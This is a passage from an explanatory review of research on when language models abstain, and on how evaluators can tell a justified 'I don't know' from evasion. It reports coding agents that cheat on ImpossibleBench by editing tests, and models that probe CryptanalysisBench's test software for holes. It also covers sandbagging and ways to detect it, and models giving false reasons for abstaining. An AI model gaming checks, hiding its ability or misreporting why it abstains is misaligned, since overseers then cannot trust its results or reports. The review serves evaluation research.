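A model trained in this way still answers everything, and somebody has to decide what level of confidence is high enough. In 2025, Wu and colleagues tried to train a model directly to follow a stated target, but its error rate hardly changed with the target. Mohamadi and colleagues argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every penalty, and trained separate models for different penalties.

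*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mundane explanation. The usual training algorithm takes a group of attempts at the same question, subtracts the average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose a model gets four attempts wrong and abstains on four others. The adjusted rewards are −1 for each error and +1 for each abstention whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9, because the division cancels the difference. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the model could learn very little about the confidence target.

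He and colleagues left out the division. Large penalties then dominated the training and made it unstable, so they multiplied all the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)^b and raised b gradually from 0 to 1. This doesn't change whether answering is better than abstaining, because the multiplier is positive and the same for every reward. By the end of training, the reward was 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for an error, and 0 for an abstention.

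The resulting models did respond to the target. As it rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a model with 4 billion parameters increased its abstentions from about 19 to 49 per cent of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the 90 per cent target. That works out to wrong answers falling from about 26 to 10 per cent of all questions, and correct ones from about 55 to 41 per cent. The stricter target therefore removed about 16 wrong answers and 14 correct ones per hundred questions.

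That loss comes from caution. When the researchers set the target to zero, so that the model had to answer, its accuracy was 57.4 per cent, compared with 58.2 after ordinary training. For a 30-billion-parameter model the figures were 64.1 and 64.0, so learning to abstain did not measurably reduce its accuracy when it had to answer.

Averaged over the targets, the larger model's accuracy fell short of the target by only 0.1 percentage points when pooled over eight benchmarks, but by 37 points on SimpleQA-Verified, which consists of obscure facts. The model was worst at following the target where it most often lacked the answer, so the method may also fail on out-of-reach questions.

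### One question without an answer

In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) found that Qwen3-4B's written reasoning identified the problem in nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but the model still gave an unsupported answer to 43 per cent of those. They tried to correct this by training on a single question, which asks how much a 36-minute payphone call costs if the rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but leaves out the initial rate.

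The method uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher has an instruction to answer if the given information is sufficient and to abstain if it isn't. The student doesn't have this instruction. The student writes 32 attempts at the payphone question, and training shifts its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. After ten rounds, the student behaves much as if it had the instruction. Nobody has to label the question as unanswerable or supply a correct reply.

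Li and Gu tested the 4-billion-parameter model on 744 new questions in mathematics, history and science.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct on answerable questions | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| With the instruction in every prompt | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 questions | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
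| Trained on the payphone question | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

The instruction alone produced most of the improvement and lowered the share of correct answers by 0.3 percentage points. Training on the payphone question raised justified abstention by another 11 points and lowered correct answers by about 3 more. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the penalty for an error. An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved much less and did worse after training than with the instruction alone.

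When Li and Gu put the missing rate back and trained on the complete question, abstention on unanswerable questions didn't improve, so the missing fact made the difference, not the extra practice. But the method can only strengthen a tendency that the instruction already brings out. Li and Gu note that it won't help if the model doesn't detect its own ignorance, and that longer training makes the model abstain too often on difficult science questions.

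It is also unclear whether a model that learned to abstain on the payphone question would abstain when asked for the 10^100th digit of pi. It might have learned to abstain only when information is missing, and still guess the digit because the definition of pi determines it.

Developers could test this by making their own unanswerable questions. They could encrypt random strings, delete some of the keys and put the rest in the prompt, then ask a model that can run code to decrypt every string. The model would lose points if it guessed when the key was missing, or if it abstained whenever it saw ciphertext.

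## How well do current models abstain?

How often a model abstains depends a good deal on why it can't answer. Researchers have collected many questions that are vague or leave out a fact, and far fewer that nobody could answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses 17 datasets from a shortlist of 82 that might contain questions a model shouldn't answer directly. It adds three more, made by deleting the background from maths and science problems, for a total of more than 35,000 prompts. It also divides some datasets by type of question, which makes 30 sets.

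| Category | Sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 5 | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | 4 | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Missing context | 12 | Who wants to major in science, Betty or James? (The text doesn't say.) |
| Unclear intent | 3 | When did "we" last miss the basketball tournament? |
| Out of date or subjective | 6 | Who is the most innovative living inventor? |

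Only the five sets in the first row resemble out-of-reach questions. One of them consists of requests such as translating an audio file, which a person could hear but a text-only model can't. Nineteen sets contain questions that are vague, lack context or assume something false. The sets vary in size, so these counts give only a rough idea of the share of questions of each type. None of the categories covers encrypted messages or calculations that would take too long.

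A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each reply abstains. Its input includes the question, the reply, any reference answers and a label showing whether the question calls for abstention. Its verdicts matched human ones 88 per cent of the time. It missed about one abstention in six, and about one in seven of the replies it classified as abstentions were not abstentions. The label may also bias it towards the expected verdict, although its instructions include a warning that labels can be wrong.

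The judge also uses a broad definition of abstention, which includes asking for clarification, correcting a false assumption and adding enough caveats to an answer. If a user asks how fast winged leopards fly, "Leopards don't have wings" counts as an abstention, though most people would call it a good answer.

The main score is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Among the models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average, 71 per cent. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 scored 66 per cent with 8 billion parameters and 68 per cent with 405 billion. The leading models generally did well on questions with unknown answers, and were close to perfect on one set of them. On a set of medical questions that left out the patient's details, some models almost never abstained.

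Models' good results on questions with unknown answers may be partly due to easy clues in the questions. For example, the year alone shows that nobody can say who will host the 2050 Olympics. Kamiński and colleagues found strong clues in the wording of similar questions.

### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them.

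| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| Its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| Its reasoning version, s1.1 | 80% | 43% |

Accuracy rose slightly, while abstention fell by an average of 24 percentage points. One maths problem was reduced to the question "How many bolts in total does it take?" The s1.1 model wrote that it needed more context, then reasoned that the question was about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. Letting it reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but didn't make it abstain more, and on some question sets it abstained less. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

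Reinforcement learning probably doesn't explain the large drop, although rewarding correct answers encourages guessing, because both of these reasoning models learned by imitating written reasoning. The researchers also tested versions of the Tülu models from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. That stage lowered average abstention only from 53 to 51 per cent in the smaller model and from 67 to 66 in the larger one. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, scored 66 per cent, close to GPT-4o's 69. The drop may therefore come from how developers made these two models, not from reasoning in general.

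Results on some later models support the same conclusion. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, drawn from many of the same datasets. Without a search tool, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B abstained on 53.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions and the ordinary version on 52.8 per cent.

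### Searching for answers that don't exist

That study mainly examined what happens when models can search. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent but made the nine models less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the decline in abstention, so the last two columns give the averages without it.

| Type of unanswerable question | Abstained, no search | Abstained, with search | No search, excluding Hermes | With search, excluding Hermes |
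|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing context | 27.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 23.2% |

For the other eight models, search made almost no difference on questions with unknown answers but still did some harm on the other two types. This makes sense, because a search for "the capital of Georgia" quickly turns up a capital, and the model may never ask whether the user meant the country or the American state, while a search for the next century's presidents turns up nothing that looks like an answer.

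Models also abstained more often when the search results included a statement that the answer was unknown. So a model asked about the potter's meal would probably do better with a page explaining that no record survives than with ten pages about Sumerian cooking.

Fruitless searching also costs money. The researchers measured the cost of each question as

tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches,

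and divided the total by the number of correct responses, counting justified abstentions as correct. GPT-4o-mini without search cost 176 units per correct response. A "deep research" system, which searches repeatedly before writing a report, cost about 38,900. When the researchers let o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while its abstention on unanswerable ones kept falling.

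Xie, Gopinath and colleagues count any search as unnecessary if the question is fundamentally unanswerable. That is a little strict, because a model may need to search to find out whether a question is still unanswerable. In late November 2026, one search would have shown a model that the Riemann hypothesis was no longer open. The wasted searches are the ones a model makes after the first few have found nothing relevant.

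### Stopping a hopeless attempt

A model with no search tool can waste effort reasoning at length about a question that lacks a necessary fact. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this from the model's words. They compared reasoning about complete school maths problems with reasoning about versions that lacked information, and picked out 102 telltale phrases such as "impossible to determine". Their system interrupts the model when these phrases become unusually frequent. The developer can then have the model say "I don't know" or ask the user for the missing fact.

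One of their two rules sets the threshold using only answerable questions. A developer runs the model on n of them, checks every 250 tokens how many telltale phrases there have been per token so far, and records the highest value for each question. The threshold is the value in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

when the developer sorts the values from lowest to highest. Here α is the acceptable chance of interrupting an answerable question by mistake. With 99 questions and α = 0.05, k is 95. If a new answerable question is of the same kind, its highest value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a mistaken interruption is at most 5 per cent.

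This guarantee doesn't cover the opposite mistake, which is letting the model keep working on a question it can't answer. In experiments with 12 reasoning models, the method improved efficiency and reliability, most clearly in mathematics. It may be less useful for a question that is complete but intractable, because a model working on the 10^100th digit of pi could fill pages with calculations and never write "impossible to determine".

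Coding agents, which write and run programs to complete a task, may be given tasks that are impossible as specified. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the automated tests so that they contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. The honest response is to report the contradiction. An agent can pass the test only by cheating, perhaps by editing the test or writing a special case for 2 + 2.

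Leading models of the time often cheated on ImpossibleBench, though the rate depended strongly on the wording of the prompt. Some models cheated much less when they had an explicit way to stop and hand the problem to a person. An agent can usually find the contradiction between the instructions and the tests by reading them, so the benchmark measures whether agents will report an impossible task more than whether they can recognise one.

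### Guessing at facts that somebody knows

The most recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), consists of difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software, which models must answer from memory. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

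The benchmark reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions).

The rate is a model's wrong answers as a share of its wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions combined. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The other three figures are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

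| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not specified | 4% |

Leading models evidently differ a great deal in how readily they guess, and the rate can change quickly between versions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had dropped from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with slightly higher accuracy. The later 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't necessarily a step backwards, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

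A model that always abstained would have a rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. In September the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model can also have a high rate and still get most questions right. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the later leaderboard, 79 per cent, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its scale suggests, Fable was wrong on about 12 per cent of all questions. Dividing that by the 21 per cent that it didn't get right gives a rate of roughly 57 per cent. The 12 per cent is more useful to a user who cares about the number of false statements, and the 57 per cent to one who wants to know what the model does when it lacks an answer.

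Somebody knows these facts, so the figures are only indirect evidence of how models handle out-of-reach questions. To abstain correctly on an obscure regulation, a model only has to recognise that it can't recall the rule. For the digit of pi, it has to recognise that a calculation it can describe is too long to carry out. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate is a good sign that it would also abstain on the potter's meal, but doesn't show whether it would wrongly claim that nobody could know a fact it just can't recall.

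Questions with encrypted, hashed or random answers would test this more directly, but AbstentionBench, AA-Omniscience and the test by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues have no category for them. The invented languages in SILICA come closer, because its designers can prove whether the examples determine an answer.

### What happens when people see the guess

A model's guess can also discourage the user from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong, so that following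 its advice would not be a sensible way to answer correctly.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No money, no AI | No money, AI | Money, no AI | Money, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI advice on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
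| 1b: recorded advice on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: as 1b, and people rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders about the money | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: as 3, but advice appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The largest fall, from 44 to 3 per cent, was in experiment 1b, which had 310 participants, but the effect was large every time. Across the groups with no money at stake, people answered 27.5 per cent of questions correctly without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. The AI must therefore have led some people to give up answers they knew or could have worked out. In experiment 2, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when AI was available and no money was at stake.

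In experiment 3, putting people's money at risk helped somewhat. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. But they still did badly with AI, declining 8 per cent of questions, getting 16 per cent right and 76 per cent wrong, and losing an average of about 36 cents over the six questions. Without AI, the average loss was about 3 cents.

The researchers expected AI advice to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no clear evidence of this in any of the three experiments. Money and AI advice seemed to act separately.

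These results don't show that AI makes people less accurate in general, because the researchers chose questions on which the advice was wrong. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the same questions correctly, though all the ones tested failed on the hardest. Anyone could also answer these questions by watching the films. A confident guess about a question that nobody can answer would be harder for a user to check, so there is reason to expect it to do at least as much harm.

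Marcoccia and colleagues classified the replies by hand, counting blank answers and random typing as declining. They had planned to check their work with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but both models were unreliable at the task. AbstentionBench relies on a much smaller model to make a similar judgement. That model's 88 per cent agreement with people is respectable, but small gaps between scores on the benchmark may not reflect real differences between the models tested.

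From experiment 1b onwards, the AI's advice was always a definite wrong answer, so participants never saw it say "I don't know." If people follow that answer as readily as they follow the AI's guesses, a model that abstained would make them more cautious too. A sixth experiment could test this by replacing some of the recorded guesses with abstentions.

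## How can an evaluator tell justified abstention from evasion?

For people to rely on a model's "I don't know", someone has to check that the model really lacks the answer, because the reply alone doesn't show this. Suppose four models receive the same encrypted letter and all reply, "I don't know what it says." The first has no key and faces a strong cipher, so its reply is true. The second could find the key by trying 65,536 possibilities but doesn't try. The third has found a likely key but isn't sure enough of it to answer. The fourth has the decrypted letter in its instructions, so its reply is false.

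An evaluator has to distinguish abstentions from evasions as well as from refusals. A model evades a question when it withholds an answer that it has or could easily get, or gives only a vague version of that answer.

### Sorting the replies

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of earlier research, uses "abstention" more broadly, for any refusal to answer. It lists five kinds of reply, which give an evaluator a useful starting point.

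| Kind of reply | Example | What the evaluator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Says it cannot assist | "I can't help with that." | Whether the reason is ignorance, harm or neither |
| Disputes the question | "That isn't a message, just random characters." | Whether the model has grounds for saying so |
| Gives several views without choosing | "It could be a yes or a no." | Whether the evidence favours one of them |
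| Sees a risk and answers with a disclaimer | "Reading someone's mail may be illegal, but it looks like a yes." | Whether the risk is real |
| Says it lacks knowledge or certainty | "I don't know what it says." | Whether that is true |

Wen and colleagues also describe how a system should decide whether to answer. It scores, from 0 to 1, how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its answer, and how well the question and answer fit human values. If any score is 0, the system doesn't answer. If all three are 1, it answers fully. For scores in between, the designer chooses how to combine them. A low score for answerability or confidence would justify an abstention, and a low score for values would justify a refusal. A model is evading if all three scores are high and it still doesn't answer.

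Some replies combine an abstention with an answer, such as "I can't read the letter, but a yes is about 70 per cent likely." Wen and colleagues call this partial abstention, and evaluators differ on how to count it. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark for robots that answer questions about their surroundings, counts a hedged best guess as an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues use an AI judge that can count an answer with enough caveats as an abstention. A safer method is to record separately whether the reply admits ignorance or doubt and whether it offers an answer.

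### Abstention and refusal inside a model

In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this two-part record to study models' activations. They collected questions paired with passages that don't contain the answer, unsolvable maths problems, and questions with false premises. They subtracted average activations for each kind, as Lavi and colleagues did, and then calculated the direction the three results had most in common. They found a separate refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

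Adding these directions to a model's activations produced different kinds of reply. One trivia question was who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of such a person when the abstention direction was added, and "I can't provide information on that" when the refusal direction was added.

Across three models, 87 to 96 per cent of replies under the abstention direction mentioned a problem such as missing information or a false premise. Under the refusal direction, 96 to 100 per cent used the language of a safety refusal. This second range is on the high side because the researchers' classifier counts phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "can't provide", which give no reason.

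For each model, Lim and colleagues added the abstention direction on 300 answerable questions that the model had previously tried to answer. The table shows the results.

| Model | Full abstention | Partial abstention | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 | 83% | 13% | 4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 28% | 60% | 7% |

The remaining replies failed a check for garbled text. Of Qwen's 180 partial abstentions, 173 rejected the question's premise. The questions were answerable, so these replies were mostly false statements, but they still count towards the abstention rate. The direction also made models withhold answers when they had no reason to abstain. Llama replied to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no earlier conversation or context.

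The abstention and refusal directions overlapped only partly, but suppressing the abstention direction also weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests, even though the researchers had derived that direction only from harmless questions. Anyone who edits a model to make it abstain less should therefore retest its safety.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In a set about finding a phone number, one prompt might name a fictional person and another a real person whose number is private, while the two controls would ask for something the model can properly give. A probe trained to distinguish unsafe prompts from their controls also distinguished unknowable prompts from theirs, with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy.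 A probe trained on the unknowable prompts was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on the unsafe ones, where guessing would give 50. Signals specific to one kind of prompt appeared mainly in the later layers.

Probes like these might help an evaluator tell abstentions from refusals. They don't yet help with evasion, because neither study included a model that was pretending not to know. Son and colleagues also kept only the prompts that all six of their models responded to as intended, so their results come from clear cases. To detect evasion, an evaluator has to change the questions and see how the model responds.

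### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two questions that differ only in a small change that makes one of them answerable. For example, the question about the payphone call with no initial rate can be paired with the same question with the rate restored. The evaluator asks both, in separate conversations, and compares how often the model abstains on each. If the model abstained because the rate was missing, it should answer when the rate is restored. If it still abstains, either it can't solve the complete problem or it is reacting to something else, such as the topic.

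Encryption makes it easy to produce many pairs. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) disguised each of 501 texts in nine ways, ranging from the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by three places, to AES, a standard modern cipher, with a random 128-bit key. Because the texts are the same throughout, an evaluator can attribute differences in abstention to the disguise.

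The evaluator must also label the difficulty correctly. Maskey and colleagues class RSA as hard, but their version uses the number 3233, which anyone with a calculator can factor into 53 × 61 and use to work out the private key. A model that abstained "because this is RSA encryption" would match the label for a bad reason.

Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) ran into subtler versions of this problem in *CryptanalysisBench*. They asked five models to break 191 ciphers, hash functions and similar schemes. For 142 of these, they knew of no attack quick enough for the test, so they also made weakened versions, for example with shorter keys or fewer rounds of scrambling. But weakening a scheme can introduce unrelated flaws. For example, a weakened version of the hash function Twister stopped reading its input too early, so the end of a message no longer affected the hash. Each model exploited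 eight or nine such accidental flaws.

Between them, the models also broke 14 of the full-strength versions, ten through programming errors, two through gaps in the specifications and two through flaws in the designs. For a cipher called SpoC, two queries were enough to recover the entire 128-bit key. A model's claim that it can break a supposedly unbreakable scheme may therefore be correct, and the evaluator needs a way to check it.

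### Planted answers

An evaluator can check the model's reply if they planted the answer themselves. They make up a random secret, encrypt it, store the key where the model can't reach it, and compare the reply with the original secret.

In CryptanalysisBench, a separate program holds the keys and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The model submits its attack as a script, which the system runs again on fresh secrets, so a lucky guess or a memorised answer doesn't count. For tasks with two possible answers, the script has to win at least 17 of 20 rounds. The probability of doing that by tossing a coin is

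(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 ≈ 0.13 per cent,

where the numbers in brackets are the ways to win exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 rounds.

Keeping the key out of the models' reach takes some care, because most models that judged a full-strength scheme secure spent their remaining time looking for holes in the test software. Claude Opus 4.8 usually built its own copy of the scheme, tried a real attack on it, and then conceded. An abstention like this is about as well supported as one can be, because the evaluator can inspect the failed attack.

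An evaluator can also use planted answers to reveal hidden knowledge by removing the option of saying "I don't know". *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes the principle, which comes from psychologists' tests for faked memory problems. On questions with two options, someone who doesn't know the answers will get about half of them right. Someone who scores far below half must know many of the answers to avoid them. With 100 questions, guessing would give 30 or fewer right answers only about four times in 100,000.

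But a score of about half doesn't prove ignorance, since a model that knows the answers can choose at random. The test may miss less deliberate behaviour too. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which Cacioli told small models to underperform and found no score significantly below chance in any of 12 conditions. According to *Below-Chance Blindness*, small models given such instructions favour a particular position in the list of options, whether or not it holds the right answer.

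Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, looks for signs in a model's activations that it recognizes the correct answer. The method is based on a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and watches for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto starts with multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to hide the answer, then subtracts the average activations on the wrong options from those on the right ones to get a "recognition direction". On a new question, the method picks the option whose activations point furthest along that direction.

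When eight models were told to answer wrongly, the method still found the right option 70 to 87 per cent of the time. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, it did so 28 to 40 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Its success rate also fell to about this level after "unlearning", training intended to remove dangerous knowledge.

This is the most direct test of whether a model can't answer or won't, but it requires access to the model's activations, and Dingeto acknowledges that a model can be trained to evade it. It also detects only answers the model already has, so it would miss a model that could find a key by running a short program but never runs it.

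### Checking the stated reason

A good abstention comes with a reason, and some reasons are much easier to check than others.

| Stated reason | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| "This is encrypted, and I don't have the key." | Look at how the text was made and whether the prompt includes a key |
| "The question doesn't give the initial rate." | Read the question |
| "I would have to try about 2^128 keys." | Redo the calculation |
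| "I know of no surviving record." | Search for one |
| "This is too complex." | Ask for a more specific reason |

A model can say "too complex" after almost any behaviour, so the phrase should earn it little credit on its own. Human raters for *SEAT* (2025), a method for adding new knowledge to models, also check that an abstention refers to the question, and prefer "I do not know who wrote Harry Potter" to a bare "I don't know". The more specific answer shows that the model has processed the question, but a model can easily repeat a question without trying to answer it.

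A reason must also be strong enough to justify the abstention. "This is encrypted" is true of a Caesar cipher, but it is a poor reason to abstain, because anyone can break the cipher by trying 25 shifts. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) praises a model for giving up on a logic puzzle after its reasoning led to a contradiction, and calls this a genuine impasse. The model's reason was checkable, but in a puzzle about who is telling the truth, a contradiction usually shows that one of the assumptions was wrong, which is progress rather than a reason to stop.

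Other reasons for abstaining are false. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a medical question about vaccine vial monitors, labels that change colour as a vaccine is exposed to heat. The options compare the colours of the label's circle and square, and the answer key marks one option as correct. The model chose "I don't know" on the grounds that the question lacked context about what the device looks like. The paper presents this as a correct abstention. The question is badly worded, but a medical student would be expected to know what the label looks like. "I don't remember how these labels work" would have been more honest.

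*DeclineCraft* (2026) builds this distinction into its scoring. When a question concerns something the available sources don't mention, it counts "I couldn't verify that this exists" as a correct abstention, but not "this doesn't exist", because the model has no evidence for that claim. On answerable questions, it counts such a denial as a wrong answer. By that rule, most of Qwen's partial abstentions in the study by Lim and colleagues would have been errors.

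### Changing the wording or the stakes

An evaluator can also ask each question twice, changing only something that doesn't affect what the model knows, and count how often the model abstains one time but not the other.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic problems whose conclusions were either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5 per cent of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had much the same effect, and one model wrote that it was choosing "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to exam questions with four options changed very little.

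Ling and colleagues then took the problems on which the models had abstained and removed the extra option. The models got about 66 per cent right, which the researchers take as evidence that they could have answered. That is only partly true. If a model either knows an answer or tosses a coin, a score of 66 per cent means that it knows k of the answers, where

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k = 0.32.

On this estimate, the models knew only about a third of the answers. If they couldn't tell which third, they would have been right to abstain under a confidence target of 75 per cent. Their explanations were worse than their decisions. All of the problems had answers, but when asked whether they had abstained because of their own limits or because the problem had no answer, the models said the problem had no answer in 94.6 to 100 per cent of cases.

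Repeating a question isn't enough to expose such behaviour, because a consistent bias can make a model abstain consistently. When Ling and colleagues asked each of these questions three more times, the models abstained every time on 66 per cent of them.

The effect of changing the stakes is harder to interpret, because a model should abstain more when mistakes carry a higher penalty. The evaluator should therefore ask for a probability as well as an answer. The probability should stay the same when the penalty rises, because the penalty provides no evidence about the question.

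Some stakes should not affect how often a model abstains. If a prompt says that the developer will restrict any model that is good at breaking codes, and the model then abstains far more often on weak ciphers, it is probably sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability).

The reasons models give for abstaining may also shift with incentives. *Honesty over Accuracy* examined 44 abstentions by models trained with different penalties for errors. Models trained with low penalties mostly suggested that they could solve the problem given more time, while those trained with a penalty of 10 more often described the problem as genuinely difficult. The sample is small, but the difference is another reason to check explanations against the problem.

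### Two hundred encrypted messages

An evaluator can combine these tests in one experiment. They could make two copies each of 100 pages of English and add a new random four-digit PIN to every copy. They would then encrypt all 200 copies with the same standard cipher, using a different 128-bit key for each, and ask a model that can run code what the PINs are.

The prompts differ only in how many leading bits of the key they say are zeros. For the weak set, the prompt truthfully states that the first 112 bits are zeros and the rest are random. That leaves 2^16 = 65,536 possible keys, which a short program can try in about a second. For the strong set, only the first 8 bits are zeros, leaving 2^120 keys, or about 1.3 × 10^36. All the ciphertexts look equally random. Suppose two models produce these results.

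| | Abstentions on 100 weak messages | Abstentions on 100 strong messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 95 | 90 points |
| Model B | 95 | 95 | 0 points |

If the evaluator had used only strong messages, the models would have looked identical. The useful figure is

abstention rate on the strong set − abstention rate on the weak set.

A model that always abstains or always answers scores zero. With 100 messages in each set, chance would rarely change either model's difference by more than about 6 points.

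Model B's zero shows that its abstentions don't depend on whether the answer can be found. This doesn't prove evasion, because Model B may be unable to search for a key. The evaluator can then tell it to write a program that tries all 65,536 possibilities. If it now reads 95 of the weak messages, it could easily have found those PINs before, so its earlier replies were evasions, whether or not it meant to hide anything. If it still fails, inability is a better explanation. Its stated reasons may also help, since "There are far too many keys to try" is true of the strong messages but false of the weak ones.

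Model A isn't perfect, since it gave PINs for five strong messages. Five blind guesses have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including a correct PIN. If one were correct, the evaluator should first suspect that the PIN had leaked or that the keys weren't random.

### Coverage and errors

Evaluators need to report coverage (the share of questions a model answers) alongside the error rate (the share of those answers that are wrong), because a model can reach an error rate of zero by answering one easy question and abstaining on the rest.

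Suppose both models are right whenever they give a PIN for a weak message and wrong whenever they give one for a strong message. Model A answers 100 of the 200 questions and gets 5 wrong, so its coverage is 50 per cent and its error rate is 5 per cent. Model B answers 10 and gets 5 wrong, so its coverage is 5 per cent and its error rate is 50 per cent. Although Model B abstains far more often, its answers are less reliable.

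These figures describe one level of caution. To measure others, the evaluator can require a best guess and a confidence for every message, then count only the answers whose confidence is above a cut-off. Repeating this with lower cut-offs produces a curve, which for Model A might include these points.

| Answers counted | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 99% or more | 45% | 0% |
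| Confidence of 50% or more | 50% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 52.5% |

Since half the messages are out of reach, no honest model can do much better. The best possible curve stays at zero errors up to 50 per cent coverage. Every answer beyond that is a blind guess, so at coverage c the error rate is about (c − 0.5)/c, which reaches 50 per cent when the model answers everything.

The curve measures how well a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, separately from how willing it is to answer. If Model B gives the same guesses and confidences as Model A when it has to answer, their curves are identical, and Model B was just setting its cut-off much too high. If Model B gets only five PINs right, its error rate at full coverage is 97.5 per cent, and it probably lacked the answers. But a model hiding its ability could also give deliberately wrong guesses when it has to answer.

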